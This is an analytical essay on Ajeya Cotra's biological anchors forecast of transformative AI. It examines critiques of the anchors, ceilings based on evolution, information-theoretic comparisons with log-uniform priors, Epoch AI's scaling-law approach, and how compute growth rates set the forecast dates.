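- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain. It plays 30,000 different video games, learns to predict text and video, and chats with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model almost a million times the size of GPT-3. Developers combine many calls to it into a kind of bureaucracy that divides tasks into smaller ones, then breed the most successful bureaucracies.
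- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. It would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's figure for natural selection. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding intelligence directly.
- Skunkworks searches for engineering designs by testing a thousand variations over a thousand generations, with simulations a million times more detailed than usual.
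- Neuromorph simulates rough copies of a scanned human brain at about 10^17 FLOP per second, so that a simulated year costs some 10^25 FLOP. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that this would lead to something transformative within five years, and said he would put it at 99% if he made no allowance for other people's disagreement. The median of Cotra's distribution is roughly 10^35 FLOP, so her answer to the same question would be about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answers 80% and otherwise agrees with Cotra should have a median date around 2040, about ten years before hers.

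The number of projects adds less support than it seems to, because one hidden obstacle to scaling could stop several of them. If each had a 37% chance of success and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 90%. But OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both depend on scaled-up neural networks continuing to improve, and Skunkworks could use a copy of OmegaStar as its designer. Kokotajlo, who described himself as a philosopher and not an AI scientist, expected that he had overestimated some possibilities and underestimated others.

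Reviewers of the post had a different objection. They first thought he was predicting that developers would soon have 10^35 FLOP, but he explained that he didn't expect this. He had inferred that six more orders of magnitude of compute had a better chance of being enough than he would otherwise have thought, because twelve more would very probably be enough. One reviewer doubted that this followed, since knowing that a trillion dollars would be enough to build something is no reason to think that a million would be. The reviewer added that if the projects would work with far less compute, he should have described them with far less.

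Kokotajlo answered with an analogy about building a bridge. Suppose a person has no idea how much steel a local bridge will need and considers anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons possible. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should rule out the largest amounts and spread the probability they had given those amounts over all the smaller ones, including 100 tons, rather than concentrate it just below the record.

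Another commenter gave an example where this fails. Two fair coins decide a score. If the first lands heads, the score is 1. If it lands tails, the score is 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A player who learns that the second coin landed heads can rule out 3. Scaling up the other two in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the correct answer is 50% each, because the second coin has no effect on whether the first landed heads. Kokotajlo replied, correctly, that learning this also rules out half of the ways of scoring 1. That is why the ratio between the two remaining probabilities changes.

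For compute, the dispute can make a difference of 13 percentage points. The log-uniform prior with a tenth set aside puts 27% on the first six orders of magnitude above 10^23 and 27% on the next six. If Kokotajlo persuades someone to put 80% below 10^35, and they scale everything below that level in proportion, the first six orders rise to 40%. But if success with so little compute would depend on an unforeseen insight that his five projects give no evidence about, the first six stay at 27% and the next six rise to 53%.

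Kokotajlo also preferred the higher figure because he thought it overconfident to put far more probability on a requirement eleven orders above GPT-3 than on one thirteen orders above. His examples would work almost as well with ten or eleven extra orders as with twelve, so the probability should begin to fall well before 10^35. If 80% must still lie below that level, some of it has to move to smaller requirements. The commenter with the coins agreed that the first few orders should gain something, but less than a proportionate share. That seems the best reading of the argument. The thought experiment lowers the upper limit for people who find its projects convincing, and raises the near-term probability by an amount that depends on why they thought a small increase might be enough.

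### If the design never works

Yudkowsky rejected the inference from a large compute estimate to an upper limit on the compute required. In his 2021 dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation provides at least a soft upper bound, meaning a figure that the true requirement is probably below. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he considered probably false. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. If so, more compute would not help, and the compute needed to train such a model would not be an upper bound on the requirement for human intelligence.

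Karnofsky replied that he did not expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he considered a design not too different from it a strong contender. Developers would have decades to improve the design before they could afford the largest runs. Yudkowsky had called the assumption tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version was probably true, though still tentative. Cotra had argued that by the time one expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky noted that she had not assumed that today's methods would be the ones to succeed.

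The disagreement is about whether any method using that much compute would work, and a more careful count of synapses would not resolve it. Cotra gives Yudkowsky's doubt a little weight in her probabilities. Someone who thinks that neural networks' performance will probably level off should put the probability that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, is enough well below her 80%.

Evolution is the only upper limit that avoids this objection, since it did produce human intelligence. Yudkowsky still considered it irrelevant, because he thought human researchers who invent and test designs use computation too differently from natural selection for the amounts to be worth comparing. Karnofsky agreed that 10^43 would be a poor median, but thought that people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. That is enough to make the figure an upper limit, provided that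 it covers everything a rerun of evolution would require.

### Whether the evolution figure is a ceiling

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) argued that Cotra's estimate is too low because it counts only nervous systems. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation would also have to compute the animal's surroundings, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. A world like that of the video game Minecraft runs on hardware that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere might exceed the capacity of any supercomputer.

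Cotra thought the models would probably take more computation than their environments, partly because game-playing systems and the games they played used similar amounts at the time. A commenter on Sempere's argument checked whether that could hold for a whole planet. Adding less than 50% to the 10^25 FLOP per second for Cotra's worms would provide nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square on Earth, roughly what a high-end graphics card delivers. Divided among 10^21 worms, however, the added computation is only a few thousand FLOP per second each. If each worm needed its own graphics card of 10^11 FLOP per second, the total would rise from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP, though the commenter did not think the worms mattered that much.

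Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt tried to narrow this down in a 2023 mentorship project, described in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. Designing such a world means speculating about what evolution might have needed rather than measuring what it used, which undermines the reason for choosing evolution as an anchor.

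Ahuja and Schmidt also collected other people's estimates. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every molecule. The estimate multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover other organisms and the environment, and by one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The result is 10^60 FLOP, the same number that the sceptic in the comment thread had used as a hypothetical. They considered the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP per atom far too low.

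Ege Erdil started instead from the energy that the Earth receives and radiates, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at the temperature of outer space, this much energy would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, living things use far more than the minimum energy, most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution, and the Earth is much warmer than space. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

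Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the rates at which the human brain and the human body turn energy into computation. The brain's rate gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the body's gave 2 × 10^40, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41. They considered these conservative upper limits because most animals probably process information less efficiently than people do.

The close agreement with Cotra provides less support than it appears to. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, the Earth's whole energy budget over a billion years would support about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reducing that to 10^40 takes more than six orders of magnitude, presumably to exclude sunlight that never powered a nervous system, and that share is harder to measure accurately than sunlight itself. The energy method doesn't resolve Sempere's objection either. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged that simulating a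 physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so even the Earth's entire energy budget might not be enough to simulate the Earth.

Erdil raised another doubt in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Evolution may have run on a vast number of planets and produced intelligence on very few of them. Intelligent observers would find themselves only on those few planets, so evolution's success on Earth does not show that another run of the same length would succeed.

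A model by the economist Robin Hanson allows a rough estimate of the correction. Suppose intelligence required N hard steps, each of which normally takes much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them in a time T is then proportional to T^N. The discussion of Erdil's question used Hanson's model to put the chance for a single planet at about 10^-20. Making success likely would therefore take 10^(20/N) times as long, which is a factor of about 50 for twelve steps and about five million for three. Ahuja and Schmidt allowed for an increase of up to a factor of a million. The correction may be unnecessary if the abilities that matter arose within the last ten million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

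Other considerations lower the requirement. Cotra pointed out that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Kokotajlo thought a millionfold reduction was plausible because breeders who select for one trait get results far sooner than wild populations do.

The table shows how much these disputes matter to someone who spreads probability evenly over the exponent from 10^23 up to each proposed ceiling and assigns none above it.

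| Basis for the ceiling | Ceiling (FLOP) | Probability per order of magnitude | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at the human body's rate | 2 × 10^40 | 5.8% | 10^31.7 |
| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 10^41 | 5.6% | 10^32 |
| Round figure used in the debate | 10^43 | 5.0% | 10^33 |
| Erdil's energy bound | 10^45 | 4.5% | 10^34 |
| Cotra's count with six orders added for luck | 10^47 | 4.2% | 10^35 |
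| A graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | 4.0% | 10^35.5 |
| Every molecule simulated | 10^60 | 2.7% | 10^41.5 |

Apart from molecular simulation, the ceilings differ by nearly eight orders of magnitude, but the probability assigned to each order only varies between 4% and 5.8%. The chance that the next three orders will be enough is therefore between 12% and 17% under any of these ceilings. The median varies much more, by almost four orders. If the probability is spread evenly below the ceiling, the evolution figure is therefore more useful for judging whether AI could come soon than for choosing a central date. Sempere also expected his objection to have little effect on most forecasts. He suggested changes of between 0.1% and 10%, with larger ones only for people who had relied mainly on evolution.

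## How far the anchors concentrate probability

A critic who suspects that Cotra's distribution is too wide to be useful can test this by comparing it with a log-uniform prior between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP. Her distribution puts more probability than the prior on some orders of magnitude and less on others, but the difference is small. The information gain is about a fifth of a bit, equivalent to narrowing the prior's range from twenty orders of magnitude to a little over seventeen.

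### Measuring concentration in bits

Humbali appealed to entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. When all the possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one, if each question rules out half of what remains. Sixteen possibilities take four questions, so their entropy is 4 bits. Twenty equally likely orders of magnitude have an entropy of log2(20) = 4.32 bits. An uneven distribution over the same twenty orders has less entropy, because someone who asks about the likely orders first will usually finish sooner.

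Relative entropy compares two distributions. Let p be the probability that the anchored distribution gives to an order of magnitude, and q the probability that the prior gives to it. The relative entropy is the sum, over all the orders, of

p × log2(p/q)

If the ignorance prior q is uniform, the relative entropy of the anchored distribution p with respect to q equals the drop in entropy from q to p. It is also p's expected advantage over q in log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. This expectation assumes that p is right, and concentrating probability in the wrong place makes the score worse.

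A bell curve over the exponent with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude has an entropy of log2(4.13 × s). The table uses this formula for curves centred near the middle of the range, so nearly all of their probability falls inside it.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Entropy (bits) | Gain over the log-uniform prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.05 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 0.7 |
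| 4 | 4.05 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.37 | None |

Each halving of the standard deviation gains exactly one bit of information. A forecaster whose typical error is five orders of magnitude would do about as well by spreading the probability evenly over twenty orders of magnitude.

### Rebuilding Cotra's mixture

The reconstruction below uses Cotra's weights, medians and low-end cut, but not her computer model. It replaces each anchor's distribution with a bell curve over the exponent, and the width of those curves matters most. A plausible width is suggested by her low-end cut, which removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. A bell curve centred on 10^31 FLOP loses 10% to the same cut if its standard deviation is 4.5 orders of magnitude, but only 3% if it is three. For the lifetime anchor, a standard deviation of 4.5 implies a loss of 33%, close to the 30% that Cotra reported.

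The reconstruction therefore gives all six anchors a standard deviation of 4.5. This leaves out the long tails of the lifetime and evolution anchors, and it makes the genome anchor too wide, because Cotra's distribution for it was narrower than those for the neural network anchors. The median of the rebuilt mixture is about 10^35.4 FLOP, in line with the usual reading of her forecast.

Every column in the next table assigns 10% probability to "no anchor is enough" and counts it as above 10^43 FLOP. The third column is a log-uniform prior with Cotra's low-end cut, which forecasters could make without using biology. The last column is a prior that spans forty orders of magnitude, up to 10^63 FLOP.

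| Requirement (FLOP) | Anchored distribution | Log-uniform prior | Log-uniform with the cut | Forty-order prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^27 | 4.5% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 10^27 to 10^39 | 66% | 54% | 60% | 27% |
| 10^39 to 10^43 | 13% | 18% | 20% | 9% |
| Above 10^43 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 55% |

The anchored distribution assigns at most 6.5% probability to any single order of magnitude, compared with 4.5% under the log-uniform prior. Within the limits, its entropy is 4.12 bits, a gain of 0.20 bits over the log-uniform prior. If the requirement were drawn from the log-uniform prior, someone using the anchored distribution should expect to lose about 0.35 bits.

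The result doesn't depend much on the assumed width. This table compares the anchored distribution with both versions of the twenty-order prior, again only within the limits.

| Version of the mixture | Gain over the log-uniform prior (bits) | Gain over the log-uniform with the cut (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights, standard deviation 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Cotra's weights, standard deviation 3 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
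| Cotra's weights, standard deviation 1 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights, standard deviation 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The third row shows the result if Cotra had known what each anchor implied to within about a factor of ten. This assumption is deliberately generous, because the uncertainty in the horizon alone is nearly that large for the neural network anchors. Even then, the mixture would gain only about half a bit, because the anchors differ so much.

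The gain rises to about 0.9 bits against the forty-order prior, counting the part of the anchored distribution above 10^43 FLOP, which this wider prior also covers. Most of the increase comes from the upper limit, because halving a range gains one bit wherever the anchors lie inside it. A forty-order prior isn't absurd, since simulating every molecule on Earth would take an estimated 10^60 FLOP, which would put the ceiling 37 orders above 10^23. Someone who started with that wide a range and then accepted Cotra's evolution figure would have learned something substantial. The critics' charge holds for people who already accept the limits but is much weaker for others.

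A fifth of a bit is an average over the whole range, and it can hide a large difference in the part that matters for a decision. Developers will reach the lowest orders of magnitude first. Suppose a foundation would fund emergency preparations if the chance that 10^27 FLOP is enough were above 10%. It would fund them under the log-uniform prior, which gives 18%, but not under Cotra's anchored distribution, which gives 4.5%. More than half of this difference comes from the low-end cut, but even with the same cut the log-uniform prior gives 10%, more than twice Cotra's figure. Over the next four orders of magnitude, from 10^27 to 10^31, the anchored distribution and the log-uniform prior each give about 18%, so anyone whose decision depends only on that range can use either.

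The anchored distribution would score about half a bit better than the log-uniform prior if the true requirement were near 10^34 FLOP, but about two bits worse if it were below 10^27 FLOP.

### An even spread or a peak for each method

Kokotajlo once defended, as a starting point, spreading the probability evenly over the seventeen orders of magnitude between one human lifetime's computation and evolution's. He was discussing whether the brain's complexity shows that AI will be hard to build. A commenter objected that the probability should peak where brute-force evolution would be expected to succeed, and that lower amounts of computation should get probability only because some other method might succeed there. The commenter wrote that an evolutionary search with enough computation for only ten to a hundred agents has a chance of success much closer to zero than to 4%.

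Kokotajlo agreed about brute-force evolution. His even spread was a first estimate of the chance that some method would work, including ones nobody had listed. He thought it better to list the possible strategies and give each its own bell curve, which is roughly what Cotra did. But a forecaster who doubts that the list is complete should also doubt the resulting distribution.

Kokotajlo and the commenter also disagreed about what a developer could do with a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, which is enough to train a thousand brain-sized candidates. The commenter argued that if a thousand candidates are enough, then making models larger must already have solved most of the problem, leaving only the last details to the search. The commenter compared the harder case to a company that has a printer that places individual atoms and a thousand tries to make useful robots that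 copy themselves, but no good idea how to do it. Kokotajlo accepted the argument about scaling but suspected that he and the commenter had different intuitions about the robots. The commenter expected AI soon in any case, because the remaining problems did not seem very big.

The commenter had the better principle for shaping the distribution. Someone who knows how much compute brute-force evolution would need shouldn't spread that method's probability over amounts far too small for it. Cotra followed this principle, but her result is very close to Kokotajlo's shortcut. With equal weights, her six bell curves add up to a distribution only 0.04 bits away from a log-uniform prior with the same low-end cut. The curves are wide and their centres are a few orders of magnitude apart, so each fills the gaps between its neighbours. They would make a larger difference if they were narrow, or if most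 were centred within the same few orders of magnitude.

### Averaging the anchors or multiplying them

Averaging the anchors also keeps the mixture wide. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, thought that averaging threw information away. In his view, the anchors are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, so one should multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result to total one. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post about the review, quotes his remark that if two distributions hardly overlap, their product can peak between them, at the least unlikely compromise.

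Multiplying the distributions for Cotra's six anchors, instead of mixing them, would give a far narrower distribution. If each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude, the product has a standard deviation of 4.5/√6, or about 1.8. It would be centred near 10^34 FLOP and would gain 1.4 bits over the log-uniform prior, seven times as much as the mixture gains.

Readers of the review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than measurements. If the short-horizon anchor describes the successful training run that needs the least compute, the long-horizon anchor does not. Averaging is the standard way to combine hypotheses when only one can be right. The readers are correct on this point, since Cotra's weights are her probabilities for which anchor describes that run. Multiplying the anchors' distributions would also count some evidence several times, because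 the three neural network anchors share the same estimate of the brain's compute and the same formula for training data.

Roodman offered the mathematics mainly as a reason to look for a single account that reconciles the anchors. He favoured a model with two levels of training. The lower level is what one animal learns as it grows up, or the training of one neural network. The upper level is evolution, or researchers trying out different designs. Such a model could justify a narrower distribution if evidence about each level constrained the total, whereas multiplying the existing anchors narrows the distribution without new evidence.

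### Where the concentration comes from

Little of the 0.20 bits depends on biology. Applying Cotra's low-end cut, which needs no biology, to a log-uniform prior gains 0.07 bits. Replacing her weights with equal ones, the default in the blank spreadsheet she provided for other forecasters, lowers the mixture's gain from 0.20 to 0.14 bits. That leaves roughly 0.07 bits for the positions and shapes of the six anchors. Almost any set of wide bell curves would produce part of this, because their sum tends to thin out near the ends of the range. The exact split depends on the order in which the parts are removed.

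The biological figures mostly determine where the distribution lies. If the brain performs ten times as many operations per second as Cotra assumed, the medians of the three neural network anchors all rise by nearly two orders of magnitude, but their widths don't change. She chose the width on other grounds, and for the lifetime and evolution anchors she based the spread of about five orders of magnitude on her beliefs about progress in algorithms.

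Judgement also affects where the anchors are placed. Cotra based her thousandfold multiplier for the lifetime anchor partly on a brief comparison of human technology with natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers. Human manufacturing costs tended to be three to five orders of magnitude higher than nature's, while the energy efficiency of the finished product was only one to three orders worse. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing. An earlier version of the forecast used roughly one lifetime's computation without the multiplier, and its combined distribution had two separate humps.

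Cotra left the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP even though she expected researchers to improve on natural selection. She did so partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation, and leaving the figure alone seemed an easy way to compensate. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which made little sense because the evolution anchor assumes less efficient methods.

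The weights are even easier to change. Ahuja and Schmidt list a proposal by Marius Hobbhahn to cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Sharing those seven points proportionally among the other anchors would lower the probability above 10^39 FLOP from 30% to about 26%. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adjusts the anchor weights to allow for pandemics, wars and economic disruption, then tells readers to look mostly at the final distribution. That may be a sensible way to get a personal forecast from the spreadsheet, but the weights then no longer measure how plausible each anchor is.

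Better data from machine learning can shift the neural network anchors upward without narrowing them. Cotra's exponent of 0.8, which links training data to model size, came partly from such data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which implies an exponent of 1. A commenter who had rebuilt the neural network anchor entered the new exponent and halved the uncertainty around it. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders and the 95th by about 3.5, so the range widened by about 1.5 orders. This happened partly because an error in model size has a larger effect when the exponent is higher.

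### A distribution from scaling laws

The Direct Approach is a useful comparison because it derives a compute requirement without biological quantities such as synapse or worm counts. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed deriving the requirement from scaling laws. *Now this is forecasting* explains that these are simple numerical relationships between a model's size, training data, cost and performance.

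Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much training a model would need before a trained judge could no longer tell its output from a human expert's. Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, turned the idea into a forecast and took scientific papers as its example of a task that could transform the economy. It used the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The difference between L and E measures how far the model is from a perfect predictor. When this difference shrinks tenfold, an ideal judge needs about ten times as much text to recognise that the model wrote it.

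Epoch AI put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so shrinking the difference tenfold takes about 900 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises about three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. A tenfold uncertainty about how long the model must fool the judge therefore becomes an uncertainty of about 6.5 orders of magnitude in training compute.

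A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, but Epoch AI's 80% range for the text a human judge would need ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. With everything else held constant, the two ends of that range differ by about 13 orders of magnitude in training compute. Epoch AI's median estimate was that human judges need 53 times as much text as ideal ones, and it gave a 70% chance that the true factor was between about 10 and 290. That range spans nearly ten more orders of magnitude in training compute. Epoch AI polled its own staff for both estimates and called the second perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

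Together, these two inputs imply a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, compared with 5.8 for a log-uniform prior over twenty orders. This rough calculation treats the inputs as independent and the scaling law as exact. Including the uncertainty in α and β would widen the distribution further.

Epoch AI then treated the result as a soft upper bound, because developers might find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying its distance from 10^25 in orders of magnitude by 5/7. A requirement of 10^39 FLOP became 10^35, for example, and the standard deviation fell from seven orders of magnitude to five. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small requirements because training runs of up to about 10^25 FLOP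 had not produced transformative AI, much as Cotra had done with 10^23.

A bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude concentrates probability no more than an even spread across twenty, so dropping the biological anchors did not produce a narrower distribution. The Chinchilla scaling law comes from models trained on internet data, a firmer basis than any estimate of evolution's computation. But Epoch AI had to extend the law far beyond those models, and the end point depends on how much text a judge would need to tell a model from a human. Epoch AI's median date was 2029, two decades earlier than Cotra's. Distributions of similar width can therefore give very different dates when combined with different assumptions about spending and algorithms.

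Barnett's personal estimates were narrower. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he gave 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as his central range with 2022 algorithms, and about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He later described a distribution centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. That would gain roughly 0.7 bits, more than three times the gain from Cotra's mixture. He had lowered the published distribution by a few orders of magnitude because it described an upper bound, so the extra concentration depends on his judgement of how much less compute the alternatives would need.

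Later forecasters changed the compute requirement less than they changed other parts of the forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, two models of how AI would affect the economy and its own development, both set the training requirement for AGI by the same method as Cotra. They added the effect of AI on AI research. Each splits software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much additional effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As automation spreads, each order of magnitude of effective compute takes less time to cross, even if the forecaster is no surer which one contains the requirement.

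## How the range of compute becomes a range of dates

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster needs a growth rate for effective compute. Whether the framework can produce almost any date therefore depends on that growth rate as well as on the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute distribution and relatively little on chip prices, spending and algorithms, the three inputs that set the growth rate.

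### Years per order of magnitude

Suppose effective compute was 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and multiplies by a constant factor g every year. It reaches a requirement of R FLOP in the year

2020 + (log10(R) − 23) / log10(g)

Dividing the range of compute, in orders of magnitude, by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year gives the range of dates in years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander put the growth that Cotra expected at about 3.6 times a year and the growth since 2020 at about 10.7 times. An order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the first rate and a little less than one year at the second.

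The log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP has its median at 10^33, ten orders of magnitude above the starting point. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it reaches the median in 2038 and the top of the range in 2056. At a factor of 10.7, those dates are 2030 and 2039. The twenty orders of magnitude in the prior therefore span 36 years at the slower rate and 19 at the faster one.

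Alexander's review also gives 2030, the result of rerunning Davidson's more elaborate model with measured growth. The match with a prior that has almost no biology in it is partly a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the anchors contribute nothing.

### Assumed and measured growth

Alexander took his comparison from John Croxton's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Croxton checked Davidson's assumptions against data from Epoch AI, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

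The measured growth of 10.7 times a year is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a 3.0-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's total is also 3.6, by coincidence, but she expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, which implies that physical compute would grow about 2.8 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between her total and the measured one. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but neither allowed for training runs getting longer. Correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would raise her total to 8.3 times a year and put the log-uniform median in 2031.

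Cotra's figure for algorithms rested mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 network. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody had yet achieved, and that such a task might need progress on several problems at once. She said that readers could reasonably adjust the rate in either direction, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

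Her adjustment explains nearly a third of the difference between 30% and 200% a year, again on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the evidence she used. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already made the largest gains on matching AlexNet, an easy task, whereas the most advanced systems still had a lot of room for improvement. He thought that Cotra had little choice of data. But David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on his review, noted that Hernandez and Brown had also found halving times between 25 days and six months on other tasks, mostly harder ones. Even a six-month halving time means a fourfold gain each year, more than the threefold gain in the later data.

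The measured rate is uncertain, because better training data can look like better algorithms. Croxton put the total at about 12 times a year and the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times, a wider gap than Alexander's. But using 12 times a year only moves the log-uniform median from 2030 to 2029.

### How Croxton got to 2030

Cotra treated progress in hardware and algorithms as steady trends. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson made both depend on research spending, which rises as AGI gets closer, and on how much of that research AI can automate. His median compute requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. According to Alexander, the changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

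Croxton brought the model's date forward to 2030 by using Epoch AI's growth figures and lowering the compute requirement, though Alexander attributed the change to the growth figures. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date Croxton took from Davidson's model, to late 2034. To lower the requirement, Croxton started from a guess that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Croxton applied this estimate to systems trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, which reduced the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The lower requirement alone gave 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

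The lower requirement therefore moved the date by about eight years, more than the faster growth did. Croxton acknowledged that his guess about automation was also the more debatable change. His 2030 date depends on a new estimate of how much compute AGI needs, not only on corrected growth rates.

His requirement is also close to the log-uniform median of 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He counted in FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Two years of threefold improvement make his figure equivalent to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Fast growth would have kept the dates close even if the requirements had been far apart. At a constant 10.7 times a year, even Davidson's original 10^36 FLOP, a thousand times the median, would be reached in 2033, only three years after 2030. The agreement on 2030 is therefore weak evidence about the anchors.

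### When growth slows

Constant growth simplifies Cotra's model, in which growth slows over time. She expected the largest training run to cost a billion dollars by 2025, and the cost then to double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's economy. If effective compute instead grew by a factor of 3.6 every year, it would reach 10^35.4 FLOP, the median of her rebuilt mixture, in 2042, ten years before her published median.

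We can estimate roughly how much it slows from her published dates. If she gave 10% by 2031, and the rebuilt mixture has 10% of its probability below 10^28.5 FLOP, then about that much compute must be affordable by 2031 in her model. The table repeats this calculation for her other dates, then applies the same growth to two log-uniform priors. Both priors assign 10% probability to "no anchor is enough", and the last column also applies her low-end cut.

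| Year | Cotra's forecast | Affordable by then (FLOP) | Yearly growth since the previous date | Log-uniform prior | Log-uniform with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 10^28.5 | 3.2 times (from 2020) | 25% | 18% |
| 2052 | 50% | 10^35.4 | 2.1 times | 56% | 52% |
| 2100 | Nearly 80% | 10^41 | 1.3 times | 81% | 80% |

The median dates are 2048 for the plain prior, 2051 for the prior with the cut, and 2052 for Cotra. The critics are right that the anchors barely change the median once a forecaster accepts Cotra's limits, growth rates and reading of the industry's record; the shift is about a year. But the anchors matter more in the near term, where they lower the probability for 2031 from 18% to 10%.

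The upper limit matters much more for the median date. If the plain prior ran to 10^53 FLOP instead of 10^43, its median would move from 2048 to 2089 under Cotra's growth projection, but only from 2031 to 2036 with constant growth of 10.7 times a year. For someone who started with the wider range, the biology behind the upper limit therefore brought the median forward by about forty years if they expected growth to slow, but by only about five if they correctly foresaw how fast it would be.

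### Keeping one anchor

The rebuilt mixture supports Alexander's defence that the estimates barely change without the extreme anchors. If the weight on the other five anchors is moved to the medium-horizon anchor, and the 10% for "no anchor is enough" is kept, the median falls from 10^35.4 to 10^35.1 FLOP and the date moves by about a year.

This result depends on which anchor is kept. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, without the 10% allowance. The third column uses the slowing growth worked out from Cotra's dates.

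| Anchor kept | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's slowing growth | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2030 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2039 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2074 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2100 | 2052 | 2037 |

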